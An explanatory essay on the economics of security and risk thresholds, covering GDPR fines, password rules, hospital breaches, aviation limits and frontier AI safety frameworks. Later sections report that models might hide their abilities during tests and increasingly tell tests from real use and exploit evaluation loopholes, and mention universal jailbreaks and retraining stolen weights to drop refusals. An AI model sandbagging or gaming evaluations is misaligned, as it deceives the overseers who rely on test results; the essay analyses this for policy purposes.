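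Regulators cannot look closely at every case. DLA Piper counted an average of 443 breach notifications a day across Europe in the latest year, or about 160,000 in total, up 22%. It suggests that international tensions, new tools for attackers and new reporting laws all contributed. The increase does not show that fines have failed, since some of it may come from the reporting laws. But unless regulators' staff grew as quickly, each company had a smaller chance of a serious investigation.

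### What part of the effect comes from fines

The GDPR introduced higher fines along with duties to disclose breaches, protect data properly and collect only what is necessary. Frailey's study and Motoki and Pinto's study both measured the combined effect of these changes, so neither isolates the effect of fines.

Disclosure rules are unlikely to explain the American result, because state law already required both groups of companies that Motoki and Pinto compared to tell customers about breaches. The difference more likely came from Europe's security standards, its limits on data or its fines.

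Collecting less data could reduce thefts even if security stayed the same. Frailey cites research that found European companies stored 26% less data than comparable American ones after the GDPR. If this were the main reason for the fall in stolen packages, one might expect those still on the market to be smaller or contain fewer kinds of information. Frailey found that they were larger and contained as many kinds as before. This is evidence that storing less data was not the whole explanation, although some organisations may have deleted so much that thieves stopped targeting them.

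The effects of security standards and fines are harder to separate. In a British survey that Frailey cites, nearly two-thirds of respondents had changed how they operated because of the GDPR, and all of those had changed their security policies or practices. Standards and fines probably depend on each other, since companies would not have known what to change without a standard and might have ignored one that carried no penalty.

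The best evidence about fines alone comes from Britain in 2015, when the ICO gained more freedom to impose them but the GDPR had not yet given companies new duties. Hiring of security staff rose. The response was stronger in 2018, but it is less informative because the higher maximum fine arrived with the rest of the GDPR. The evidence reasonably supports the claim that fines make companies spend more on security, but no study here isolates their effect on breaches.

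A better test would be to make fines more likely in some industries and leave every other duty unchanged. Researchers could then count the stolen data for sale from each industry, a measure that does not depend on companies' willingness to report breaches. South Korea's new maximum fine will be hard to use as such a test because the same law changed the duties of chief executives and boards.

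## What stricter security costs in money, time and convenience

Fines, lawsuits and disclosure laws are meant to make a breach more expensive, but a firm's choice also depends on the burden of protection, which goes beyond the supplier's invoice. A second login step adds a few seconds to every sign-in, loses some customers who can't find their phones, and delays a nurse who needs a patient's record. These effects rarely appear in a security budget, but managers soon hear about them from staff and customers.

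Suppose every dollar the online shop spends on security also costs it a dollar in abandoned purchases and staff time. Because this doubles the cost of protection, the shop's best budget falls from $216,000 to $124,000, and it accepts a 22.4% chance of a breach instead of 15.8%.

If the inconvenience falls on people who have to use the system anyway, the organisation can ignore it and may demand too much security. Suppose a regulator counts the customers' $3 million loss and requires the shop to spend $400,000 on security, but each dollar spent also takes a dollar's worth of the customers' time. If the regulator also counted that time, the best budget would be $254,000.

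### Password rules and the freedom to leave

*Where Do Security Policies Come From?* (Florêncio and Herley, 2010) suggests that organisations do respond to this difference. The study examined 75 American password policies from busy websites, banks and brokers, universities, and government agencies. Florêncio and Herley opened accounts where they could to find the weakest password each site would accept, and otherwise relied on published rules.

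They measured each password rule in bits. Every extra bit doubles the number of passwords an attacker would have to try. Six digits allow a million combinations, or 19.9 bits. Eight characters drawn from capitals, small letters and digits allow about 218 trillion, or 47.6 bits. The measure is crude, since "Pa$$w0rd" satisfies a 52-bit rule but is easy to guess.

| Type of site | Median strength required |
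|---|---|
| Sites ending in .com | 19.9 bits |
| Banks and brokers | 31.0 bits |
| Large universities | 44.5 bits |
| Government | 47.6 bits |
| Any site whose users could choose another | 19.9 bits |
| Any site whose users could not | 41.5 bits |

The value at stake did not explain the differences. Fidelity, a broker that managed $1.4 trillion, accepted six-digit passwords. PayPal required less than the US tax authority (26.6 bits against 47.6), although criminals set up far more fake versions of its website in 2009 (about 32,000 against about 3,700). Sites that carried advertisements, and so earned money from visits, had a median of 19.9 bits, compared with 41.4 for the rest.

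This is a correlation in a small sample. Most of the organisations without competitors were universities and government agencies, which may have copied one another or followed federal guidelines. USAJobs, the government's recruitment site, required 52.7 bits even though Florêncio and Herley counted its users as having a choice. The University of Phoenix, which competes for online students, fits their explanation better because it required 36.2 bits, less than most large universities.

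The main result has held up in a second country. Mayer, Kirchner and Volkamer (2017), in *A Second Look at Password Composition Policies in the Wild*, checked 70 of the same sites in 2016 and added 67 German ones. Users' freedom to choose another site was the only factor associated with weaker rules in all three samples, although the German gap was small, at 26.2 bits for sites whose users had a choice and 31.0 for the rest. Among the American sites, 37 had tightened their rules and eight had relaxed them. Sites with a known password breach were not significantly more likely to have tightened theirs.

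Some sites seem not to have chosen a level. *Measuring Website Password Creation Policies At Scale*, a later and larger scan, found that 12% of websites accepted one-character passwords, often because of a default setting in the software their developers had used. It also found that the most popular sites had stronger rules than less popular ones. This does not contradict the earlier result, because medium-traffic sites had the weakest rules in 2010 too.

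### A minute a day

A precaution that seems trivial to one person can be very expensive when millions of people have to take it. Herley (2009), in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, applies this to phishing, in which criminals use fake messages and websites to steal passwords. Security experts advised people to inspect web addresses for signs of a fake. Suppose everyone did so for a minute a day:

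1. The United States had about 180 million adults online. Herley values their time at $14.50 an hour, twice the minimum wage.
2. A minute a day is about six hours a year, worth $88 a person.
3. For 180 million people, that comes to $15.9 billion a year.
4. Herley and Florêncio had estimated phishing losses at $60 million a year, or 33 cents a person.

The advice would therefore cost about 265 times as much as the fraud, even if it prevented every case. At $14.50 an hour, 33 cents pays for 83 seconds of effort a year. Herley concludes that people who ignore such advice act rationally, especially since American banks refund most of the losses.

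Stricter rules can also cost banks money. Wells Fargo had 48 million customers, and Herley puts the cost of resetting a password by phone at $10. If a stricter rule led a tenth of them to forget their passwords once, the resets would cost $48 million, far more than the bank's share of the phishing losses.

The calculation is persuasive when applied to extra advice for the general public, but it depends on an old estimate of direct losses. It is also based on a fixed amount of fraud. If people who already check addresses stopped, phishing would become more profitable and losses would probably rise.

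The result can also be very different at work, where one stolen password may expose a whole company. If 100 employees of the online shop each spent a minute a day checking messages over 250 working days, their time would be worth about $6,000 at Herley's rate. If this cut the chance of a breach by one percentage point, the shop's expected loss would fall by $20,000.

### The compliance budget

Employees can respond to inconvenient security rules by breaking them. For *The Compliance Budget*, Beautement, Sasse and Wonham (2008) interviewed 17 employees of two large companies about why they did or did not follow security policies. The employees weighed the effort against the benefits to themselves and the company. Beautement and colleagues argue that people will put only limited effort into security, and that managers should budget that effort as carefully as money.

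Suppose an employee of the online shop is willing to spend ten minutes a day on security, and the present rules take nine. A new rule that takes four minutes brings the total to 13, so the employee skips three minutes of security work. The employee will probably skip the most annoying task, which may not be the least useful. If that task is encrypting customer files, the new rule could make the shop less secure.

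In *Learning from “Shadow Security”* (2014), Kirlappos, Parkin and Sasse analysed 118 interviews at a multinational company and found that many people who broke the rules still cared about security. All 118 understood that they handled important information, and 108 said they took active steps to protect it. When the official method was too slow or didn't work, some devised their own, which Kirlappos and colleagues call "shadow security". The interviewees had volunteered through a company newsletter, so they were probably more conscientious than other employees.

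Punishment is a poor answer when too many people break the rules for managers to discipline them all. Training doesn't help much either if the rule stops people from working, and staff may resent it as another waste of time. Workarounds also mislead whoever accepts the residual risk. A hospital manager may sign off on a system in which every nurse has a separate login, when in practice a whole ward uses the login of whoever arrived first.

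### Heart attacks after a hospital breach

Security measures that slow hospital staff down can endanger patients. Choi, Johnson and Lehmann (2019) looked for harm to patients at 3,025 American hospitals between 2012 and 2016. They combined the government's list of health data breaches with Medicare's public figures on the quality of care, then used difference-in-differences to compare breached hospitals with the others. About 10% of the hospitals had been breached, according to KrebsOnSecurity (2019).

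In the three years after a breach, the time between a patient's arrival and an electrocardiogram, the standard test for a heart attack, rose by as much as 2.7 minutes. The share of heart attack patients who died within 30 days rose by as much as 0.36 percentage points, or 36 more deaths for every 10,000 heart attacks. The researchers, quoted by Alder in the HIPAA Journal, say mortality had been falling by about 0.4 points a year, so the increase offset roughly a year of progress.

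Delays of a few minutes can plausibly lead to deaths. KrebsOnSecurity describes another study, which looked at cities on marathon days. On those days, morning ambulance journeys to affected hospitals took 4.4 minutes longer, and more heart patients died within 30 days.

Choi and colleagues attribute the harm to the hospitals' efforts to improve security after the breach, such as stricter logins. The technology writer Josephine Wolff objected in Slate that their data did not show which hospitals had adopted such measures or whether the measures had delayed anyone. She calls the link "purely speculative" and fears that hospitals will avoid basic protections and suffer more attacks (article reproduced in Low, 2019, *Do More Patients Die In Hospitals That Experience Data Breaches?*).

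The objection is strong. *Do Hospital Data Breaches Reduce Patient Care Quality?*, an earlier draft by two of the researchers, presented its subject as the effect of the breach itself, and a before-and-after comparison cannot easily separate the effect of a breach from that of the response to it. The effect lasted three years, so the immediate disruption is a less likely explanation, but lasting damage from the breach or a decline in management could also explain it.

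Low suggests that breached hospitals may have had problems with patient care before they were breached. The study's method accounts for hospitals that were always badly run, but not for those that were getting worse, for example because they were short of money and cut both nurses and IT staff. Dissent (2019), in *Does improved infosec lead to delayed care and more fatal heart attacks*, also doubts the study's methods and interpretation, but gives no reasons.

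Even a much smaller effect would matter to a hospital choosing its controls. The extra dose check for infusion pumps would prevent 0.009 deaths a year. If it also slowed emergency care enough to raise heart attack mortality by 0.01 percentage points, a thirty-sixth of the highest estimate, it would cause 0.02 deaths a year at a hospital that treats 200 heart attacks a year. That is more than twice as many as it would prevent.

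Weak security delays care too. The WannaCry attack led to the cancellation of about 19,000 appointments in Britain, including operations, and forced several hospitals to send emergency patients elsewhere. A hospital therefore has to compare the delays caused by security controls with those caused by attacks, and it can do this only if it measures how long a new control takes on a busy ward.

### Measures that save time as well

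Some measures make a system both safer and easier to use. If a site accepts six-digit passwords but allows only three wrong guesses a day, an attacker would need more than 900 years to try every combination on one account. Such limits are less effective against an attacker who makes one guess on each of a million accounts, and a malicious stranger can use them to lock out the owner.

Longer passwords help mainly when a thief steals the site's file of scrambled passwords and can guess without limit. Strict rules therefore make users work harder in case the site fails to protect that file. A thief took 32 million passwords that the games company RockYou had stored unscrambled. RockYou then raised its minimum length from five characters to eight and required a mix of character types, although the theft had exposed long and short passwords alike.

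Other changes reduce the work without removing the protection:

- **Simpler rules.** Experiments that Mayer and colleagues summarise found that passwords of at least 16 characters with no other restrictions were both safer and easier to use than eight-character ones with four types of character.
- **More attempts.** University College London's *Human-centred security policy* describes research on login records that recommended allowing ten attempts instead of three, which would save staff time. Ten guesses at a six-digit code still give an attacker only a 1 in 100,000 chance.
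- **Checks where money moves.** German banks had the weakest password rules in Mayer and colleagues' samples, but they required a second code to authorise a payment. Customers who only wanted to see their balance did not need it.
- **Training for people who need it.** Herley praises a scheme that replaces discovered phishing pages with a lesson, so that only people who follow the bad link spend time on it.

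The university also claims in its account that its research had some influence on the British government's 2015 password guidance. The head of the National Cyber Security Centre later said that following the old advice was equivalent to memorising a new 600-digit number every month. The university wrote the account to demonstrate the value of its research, but it quotes testimony from the centre that the work contributed to the guidance.

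Passkeys go further by removing the password. A passkey is a secret key stored on the user's phone or computer and unlocked with a fingerprint, face scan or PIN. The website keeps only a matching public key, which is useless to a thief, and the device will not use the passkey on a lookalike site. The user has no password to remember and much less need to check web addresses. But people lose phones, so a site still needs a way to restore access, and attackers will target that recovery process if it is easier to get past.

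### When the price changes

Demirer and colleagues (2024), as reported by Frailey, estimate that the GDPR raised the cost of storing a given amount of data by 20%, and that European firms responded by cutting their stored data by 26% relative to American firms. A firm that had spent $100,000 on storage would then spend about $89,000. That saving doesn't account for the harm from keeping less data, which might include poorer sales forecasts.

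A firm likewise accepts less security risk when protection becomes cheaper or a breach becomes more expensive, because measures that were not worth buying become worthwhile. The table compares these changes for the online shop.

| Change | Security spending | Chance of a breach accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | $216,000 | 15.8% |
| Protection costs half as much | $174,000 | 11.2% |
| Protection costs twice as much | $247,000 | 22.4% |
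| A $2 million fine follows every breach | $347,000 | 11.2% |

Halving the price of protection reduces breaches as much as the fine does, and the shop spends $42,000 less than before. A smaller security budget can therefore be a sign of better security. When protection becomes more expensive, the shop spends more but is less safe.

Cheaper protection can also encourage a firm to keep more data. In Frailey's model, a firm keeps a record only if the record earns more than the cost of storing it plus the expected cost of losing it. Suppose a customer record costs the shop 10 cents a year to store and would add $2 to the cost of a breach. If the chance of a breach is 15.8%, the record must earn about 42 cents. If the chance is 11.2%, it only has to earn about 32 cents, so the shop keeps more records and a successful thief gets more.

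AI tools that find software flaws can change what attackers and defenders spend, because both can search the same program. In Ebel and Mitra's model, an attacker spends $10,000 on each attempt to win $200,000. Whether such attacks become more worthwhile depends largely on whether AI cuts the attacker's costs more than the defender's.

| Cost of an attempt | Price of protection | Spending needed to stop the attempts |
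|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | Unchanged | $925,000 |
| $10,000 | Halved | $463,000 |
| $5,000 | Unchanged | $1.93 million |
| $5,000 | Halved | $963,000 |

If both prices halve, the shop is almost back where it started. If only attacks become cheaper, stopping them costs about as much as the shop would lose by doing nothing. At $4,000 an attempt, stopping them would cost $2.4 million, more than the breach itself, so the shop would do best to add no protection and accept a 50% chance that each attempt succeeds. Its customers would also bear their own losses.

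Defenders have some advantages over attackers. A software maker can search its code for flaws before anyone else sees it, and one repair can protect every customer. But after finding a flaw, someone must write the repair, check that it doesn't break anything and install it. In a hospital, installing it may mean taking infusion pumps out of use.

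## Whether the risk can be measured well enough to set a threshold

Before a hospital takes its infusion pumps out of use to install a repair, it needs some idea of how much risk the repair would remove. Anyone who sets a limit on risk, whether a manager, court, regulator or citizens' panel, also needs a way to estimate risk, because a limit is useful only if somebody can tell whether a system exceeds it.

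### One in a billion

Aircraft designers have the best-known numerical limit. In *System Design and Analysis* (2024), its guidance for manufacturers, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which approves aircraft designs in the United States, sets the highest average probability it will accept for each severity of failure.

| Severity | Effect on people aboard | Limit per flight hour, roughly |
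|---|---|---|
| Minor | Discomfort | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Distress, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, normally with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion |

The International Federation of Airworthiness explains that the last figure comes from an overall aim of fewer than one accident from system failures in 10 million flight hours. If a large aircraft has about 100 failure conditions that could cause a fatal accident, each can account for only a hundredth of that rate, or less than one accident in a billion flight hours.

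Nobody can test an aircraft for a billion hours, which is about 114,000 years. Engineers instead test parts that fail often enough to observe, then calculate how the failures combine. Suppose either of two computers can control the aircraft, and each fails once in 100,000 hours. A manufacturer that runs 100 of them for 10,000 hours each will see about ten failures. If the failures are independent, the probability that both computers fail in the same hour is 1 in 10 billion, well within the limit of 1 in a billion. But if one failure in 1,000 disables both, the probability rises to about 1 in 100 million, ten times the limit. The FAA therefore also requires that no single failure cause a catastrophe.

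The FAA generally considers a risk calculation insufficient by itself. Manufacturers must justify their assumptions and data, and support the analysis with ground, flight or simulator tests where necessary. The FAA cannot define scenarios for calculating the risk from a faulty escape slide because evacuations happen in so many ways, so it requires particular design features or demonstrations of reliability instead. It also considers mistakes by crews and mechanics currently infeasible to quantify.

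The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from an AI industry body, attributes aviation's success with numerical limits to empirical data and well-understood failure modes. Aircraft of one type also share a design, so how one performs is evidence about the others.

### What security figures can settle

Security managers have much weaker evidence. Suppose the online shop has had no breach in ten years. Even if nothing had changed in that time, the record would be consistent with a yearly chance of a breach of up to about 26%, at the usual 95% confidence level. In practice, attackers have changed, and the shop may have missed a breach.

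Pooling many firms' records helps, but a few very large losses dominate the total. In the Cyentia Institute's data, the median incident cost $603,000 and the average was $14 million. If losses follow a lognormal distribution (a skewed curve) with that median and average, only about one incident in ten costs more than the average, and the costliest 5% account for about four-fifths of all losses. An analyst with records of ten incidents would then have a one-in-three chance of having none above the true average, and in that case would underestimate it. Underreporting adds a further error of unknown size.

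Cyber risk quantification tries to express security risk as the probability of losses of different sizes. An analyst typically divides an attack into steps, estimates a range for each, and simulates thousands of possible years. The result might be a loss that the organisation should expect to exceed in only one year in 20. Many organisations instead use a grid of categories, which hides large differences. A square for "a 1% to 10% chance of losing $1 million to $10 million" covers expected losses from $10,000 to $1 million.

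Ziosi and colleagues warn that numbers can also conceal uncertainty and create a false sense of precision. Suppose an attack has four steps, and experts estimate that each has a 20% to 50% chance of success. The whole attack then has a 0.16% to 6.25% chance of success. If the limit is 1%, the analysis cannot show whether the shop meets it.

The same analysis can still help the shop choose between controls. Halving an attacker's chance of success at any one step halves the overall risk, whatever the chances at the other steps, so a control that does this for $50,000 is better value than one that does it for $100,000. Estimating risk is therefore more reliable for comparing two versions of a system than for certifying that either is safe enough.

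Researchers have begun to apply the method to AI. Ziosi and colleagues describe one approach, which its developers have used to build nine models of cyberattack risk. It starts with an estimate of each step of an attack without AI, uses AI systems' test results to estimate how much easier AI makes each step, and combines the results. Analysts have little data on rare disasters and may have to rely on experts' judgement, and the limits of that judgement are poorly explored in this field.

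### Three kinds of AI threshold

AI companies and governments have proposed limits based on three different measurements.

| Type | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Computing-power threshold | The European Union's AI Act applies extra duties to general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations | A smaller, more efficient model can also be dangerous |
| Capability threshold | A model can give clear instructions for making a highly lethal, transmissible pathogen | The danger also depends on who uses the model and how well society can defend itself |
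| Risk threshold | A model may not raise the chance of criminals causing a stated amount of damage by more than a stated number of percentage points | Nobody can yet estimate the chance reliably |

Regulators can easily check computing power, even before training starts, but it is the measure least directly related to harm. A risk threshold limits what people actually care about, but compliance with it is the hardest to check. Most companies have compromised by using capability thresholds.

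Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, propose using risk thresholds to decide where the capability thresholds should be. Their method has three steps:

1. Decide how much risk is acceptable.
2. Model the routes by which an AI system could lead to the harm.
3. Find the capability at which the risk would exceed the limit, and the safeguards that would keep it below.

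Suppose a regulator decides that no model may add more than $100 million a year to losses from ransomware. Without the model, criminals make 10,000 serious attempts a year, 5% succeed, and each success costs $1 million. A model that raised the success rate to 6% would cause 100 more successful attacks and so reach the limit. The developer would look for the test score at which a model helps criminals that much, and make that score its capability threshold. If the developer's safeguards prevented four-fifths of the extra attacks, it could release a model that would raise the rate to 10% without them.

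The example depends on knowing how many attempts criminals make. If the number could be anywhere from 3,000 to 30,000, the model would reach the limit by raising the success rate by 3.3 percentage points at the low end or 0.33 points at the high end. For this reason, Koessler and colleagues want companies to rely mainly on capability thresholds for now. They think risk estimates should inform decisions but not determine them, and should count for more as they improve.

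Even rough risk thresholds let a company compare different risks in expected deaths or dollars. A company that instead sets capability thresholds separately for each type of risk may tolerate far more risk from cyberattacks than from biological weapons without noticing. But a risk limit fixed in advance gives the company a reason to produce a low estimate, so Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators check the estimates or require outside assessors.

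Other industries offer little help in choosing a threshold. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable yearly probability of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranged from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion. The period a threshold covers also matters, because a limit on harm within 12 months could miss a biological weapon that takes several years to develop.

Koessler and colleagues regard regulators as the most legitimate source of risk thresholds, because a threshold depends on how much risk society is willing to accept. Setting one requires judgements about the value of a life, the interests of future generations and how cautious to be when the evidence is poor. Companies already make these judgements implicitly whenever they release a model.

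### What other experts think

*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) asked 166 experts in autumn 2024 how far they agreed with 98 statements. Researchers from the University of Oxford, the OECD and the Centre for the Governance of AI worked on the survey. The table gives average answers on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

| Statement | Average |
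|---|---|
| Outsiders should be able to verify thresholds | 1.56 |
| Companies may play down risks to stay within a limit | 1.44 |
| Reliable methods for estimating risk are lacking | 1.23 |
| Risk thresholds should inform decisions to release a model | 1.22 |
| Panels of governments, companies, academics, affected people and others should set thresholds | 1.08 |
| Risk thresholds should help to set capability thresholds | 0.56 |
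| Governments alone should set thresholds | −0.42 |
| AI companies alone should set thresholds | −1.43 |

On average, the experts were neutral (0.00) on whether risk thresholds should work as a strict rule, such as a ban on releasing any model that exceeds one. This fits the 2024 proposal, but they were less enthusiastic about its main idea of using risk thresholds to set capability thresholds. Respondents from private companies were neutral on that idea (−0.08), while the rest mildly agreed (0.70).

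The preference for panels weakens the case for leaving the decision to regulators, though a regulator could adopt and enforce a panel's limit. The experts were also neutral about Starr's method of inferring acceptable risk from everyday behaviour.

The survey is limited evidence. More than half of the 379 people invited did not take part, and Schuett also co-wrote the 2024 proposal. The questionnaire had no direct question about whether thresholds are a suitable tool at all, a point some participants raised.

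By April 2026, practice still fell well short of the proposal. Ziosi and colleagues report that companies often set capability thresholds by whether harm is possible, without considering how likely it is. Companies also often leave out the safety margins that European guidance calls for and rarely explain how to judge several risks together. If a model carried ten independent risks, each with a chance of disaster just under a 1% limit, the chance of at least one disaster would be nearly 10%.

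### When the baseline moves

Developers can avoid some of these estimates by measuring marginal risk, the risk a model adds to a baseline. This is often sensible because comparisons need less data than absolute estimates. Withholding a model also prevents little harm if criminals can easily get the same help elsewhere. Koessler and colleagues recommend measuring marginal risk for dangers that existed before AI, such as cyberattacks. They want the increase stated in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far more deaths than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

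A limit on the risk each model adds does not cap the total if the baseline includes other companies' latest models. Suppose the yearly chance of a catastrophic cyberattack was 1% before AI, and each new model is allowed to add up to 0.2 percentage points to the existing risk. After ten releases the chance could be 3%, even though every developer stayed within its limit. If developers instead measured from the original 1% and shared a limit of 0.5 added points, the third release to add 0.2 points would exceed it.

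Ziosi and colleagues call this gradual rise a "boiling frog" dynamic. They also note that companies have no shared baseline. Some compare a model with human performance, some with their own previous model and others with a competitor's. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* adds that developers do not consistently say whether their baseline includes modern AI.

*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that at least six of the 13 organisations with published safety frameworks referred to risk relative to competitors' models. A company that judges risk this way might weaken its safeguards because a rival has released a similar model with weaker ones. Anthropic and OpenAI argued that this need not add much to the total risk.

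Williams and colleagues reply that, for deliberate misuse, a company that matches a rival's weaker safeguards avoids adding risk only if criminals know about the rival's model, can switch to it easily and gain nothing from using both. The argument for matching is even weaker for accidents. If one chatbot gives dangerous medical advice in one conversation in 100,000, and an equally popular one relaxes its safeguards to match, twice as many people receive such advice. A company may also misjudge a rival's safeguards, many of which are secret.

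The least careful company can then set the standard for all its competitors. Williams and colleagues point out that an airline could hardly persuade a regulator to let it cut safety measures because a competitor had killed more people. The review *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) likewise criticises Microsoft's risk assessment for depending on other companies' tolerance of risk.

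Comparisons with existing systems can be designed so that they don't erode safety. A principle in European transport regulation requires a new system to be at least as safe as the best existing ones, so the baseline can't become less safe over time. AI developers could instead keep a fixed baseline from before modern AI, though it will become harder to estimate what criminals could have done without modern AI. Developers also need to repeat the comparison after release. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends new tests whenever a model's training, tools or form of release changes materially.

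### The argument that AI risk cannot yet be bounded

Some critics think companies do not understand AI well enough for any of these limits to justify their confidence. Collman, Rogero and Brewer examined five companies' frameworks in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, a paper for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risk of human extinction from AI. They wrote in their own names, not the institute's.

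A bridge collapse can kill only a limited number of people, and engineers know roughly how bridges fail. Collman and colleagues argue that AI developers can't set similar bounds on how much harm their systems might do or how they might fail. Companies list the routes to disaster they can foresee, but may miss some. Tests show only the minimum a model can do, because users may later get more out of it and a sufficiently capable model might hide its abilities. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* reports that leading models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations.

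A good record would not be enough to measure the risk precisely either. If developers had released 100 powerful models without a catastrophe, the data would still be consistent with a risk of up to 3% per release. The next model may also have abilities that none of the 100 had, whereas the next aircraft of a type is much like the last.

According to Collman and colleagues, none of the five frameworks stated how much residual risk the company would accept, or provided for estimating probabilities. They want companies to publish the total risk they expect to cause, the reliability of their safeguards, the error rates of their tests and the residual risk they will accept. Although nobody can bound the risk, they argue that even a guess should be given as a number, and that wide uncertainty is the right result when understanding is poor. The company should then, they say, either stop or state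 openly why continuing is worth the estimated risk. The demand is reasonable, but a company could use the same uncertainty to defend a conveniently low figure.

Defenders of thresholds accept many of these weaknesses. The Frontier Model Forum argues that without limits set in advance, companies would make safety decisions case by case, which makes it harder to weigh benefits against risks. The OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* reports a discussion in which some participants noted that nuclear power was also new when people began to discuss limits for it. The escape slides are another precedent, because the FAA still requires specific protections where it cannot calculate a probability. A capability threshold can work the same way, requiring strong safeguards once a model reaches a certain ability, even if nobody knows the exact risk.

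How much an imperfect limit helps depends on how often its test fails. Suppose one new model in ten is dangerous, and a test catches four-fifths of the dangerous ones without raising false alarms. A model that passes then has about a 2% chance of being dangerous instead of 10%. That is a worthwhile improvement, but 2% is still a very large risk if the danger is a catastrophe. If models can hide their abilities and the test catches only a fifth of the dangerous ones, the chance is still about 8%, and a pass mainly gives false reassurance. Collman and colleagues found that none of the five frameworks adequately allowed for dangerous models that pass.

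## Who sets the level for the most advanced AI, and whether penalties can move it

A developer can limit what its model does only while it controls every copy. Anyone who steals the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, can run the model on their own hardware and retrain it to stop refusing dangerous requests. The developer cannot switch off or correct the stolen copy.

A developer whose model was stolen would lose some customers and part of its lead over competitors. Other people could lose far more, for instance if the thief used the model to attack hospitals or build a biological weapon. Suppose a theft costs the developer $10 billion in lost business, and one theft in 100 leads to a catastrophe that costs everyone else $10 trillion. The expected harm to everyone else is then $100 billion per theft, ten times the developer's loss.

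The online shop's formula shows roughly how such a gap affects a security budget. If the yearly chance of theft starts at 50% and the first $100 million of security halves it, a developer that counts only its own losses spends $607 million and accepts a 7.1% yearly chance of theft. If it counted everyone's losses, it would spend $2.25 billion and accept a 2.1% chance.

### Five levels of thief

Nobody knows the real figures, so developers and their critics mostly discuss which attackers a company should be able to stop. They usually use the scale from RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). The last column gives RAND's rough guide to the size of an attack at each level.

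| Level | Attack that the defences should usually stop | People, time and budget |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | An amateur's attempt | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| SL2 | A professional's moderate or untargeted attempt | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| SL3 | An attack by a criminal syndicate or an insider | Ten people, several months, $1 million |
| SL4 | A standard operation by a leading state's hackers | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
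| SL5 | A top-priority operation by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

Stopping one attack at a given level may not be enough if the attacker can try again. In Ebel and Mitra's model, a state that valued the weights at $10 billion and paid $10 million for each attempt would keep trying unless each attempt had less than about a 0.1% chance of success.

### Which thieves Anthropic planned for

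Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first framework of this kind, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). Anthropic has also revised its framework more openly than most, so the policy's revisions are the fullest record of how a developer's level of acceptable risk changes.

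The policy used "AI Safety Levels" (ASLs), which are packages of safeguards whose numbers do not correspond to RAND's. A model needed ASL-3 once it could significantly help someone with basic technical training to make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Anthropic expected the security part of ASL-3 to occupy roughly 5% to 10% of its employees.

Version 2.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from March 2025, and *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), from May, differ on which thieves that security had to stop. The table compares them.

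| Potential thief | Version 2.1 | Version 2.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal gangs, terrorists, corporate spies | Covered | Covered |
| State hackers using broad, untargeted methods | Covered | Covered |
| State hackers who target Anthropic specifically | Excluded | Excluded |
| Employees with no access to systems that process the weights | Covered | Covered |
| Employees who have such access or can request it | Mostly covered | Excluded |
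| Employees working for a foreign state | Excluded only if highly sophisticated | Excluded |

The May change therefore excluded the employees best placed to steal the weights from the threats ASL-3 must protect against. Eight days after it took effect, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model it placed under ASL-3.

Anthropic gives its reasons in the change log of *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). It was concerned that large numbers of people might use a model without safeguards to make weapons. It thought this was more likely to happen through a "universal jailbreak", a trick that gets past the safeguards on any request, than through theft of the model's weights. It also argued that few employees could steal the weights, so these employees did not significantly affect the risk.

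The first reason is sensible but incomplete, because an insider who posted the weights online would also give many people an unguarded model. The second holds only if each of those employees is very unlikely to steal the weights. A company can reasonably decide that guarding against its own engineers costs too much, but this company did so just before it had to meet the standard, and the people exposed to the risk had no part in the decision.

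### A promise that depended on rivals

Until February 2026, Anthropic described the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause catastrophic harm unless it had measures to keep the risk acceptable. Under version 2.2, if a model needed ASL-3 security against theft and Anthropic could not provide it, even temporarily by other means, Anthropic would delete the weights and pause the training of any equally capable model until the security was ready.

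Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced this with a list of what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors and a list of what it thinks the whole industry should do.

| When a model can | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation to the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic training make known types of chemical or biological weapon | Keep or improve its ASL-3 protections | Show that individuals and small teams would not become much more dangerous, even by stealing the weights |
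| Help expert teams make new types | Extend protections at least that strong to more uses | Show the same for well-resourced teams, probably with security near SL4 |
| Automate or dramatically speed up AI research | Fund ambitious security research, log all critical development work, test models' behaviour and publish the results | Show the same for leading states and for insiders up to the chief executive, probably with security near SL4 |

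Anthropic justified the change as a response to a collective action problem, in which companies acting separately get a worse result than they would by acting together. It argued that if one developer paused while others continued with weak safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

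The argument depends on comparing risks that nobody has measured. Suppose a careful developer's models carry a 1% chance of catastrophe and a careless rival's carry 5%, so the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 6%. If the careful developer pauses, only the rival's risk remains, so the pause makes the world less safe only if it raises that risk from 5% to more than about 6%. This is possible, perhaps because the rival would no longer benefit from the careful company's research or feel pressure to match its practices, but a company that earns money by continuing has a strong incentive to believe it would happen.

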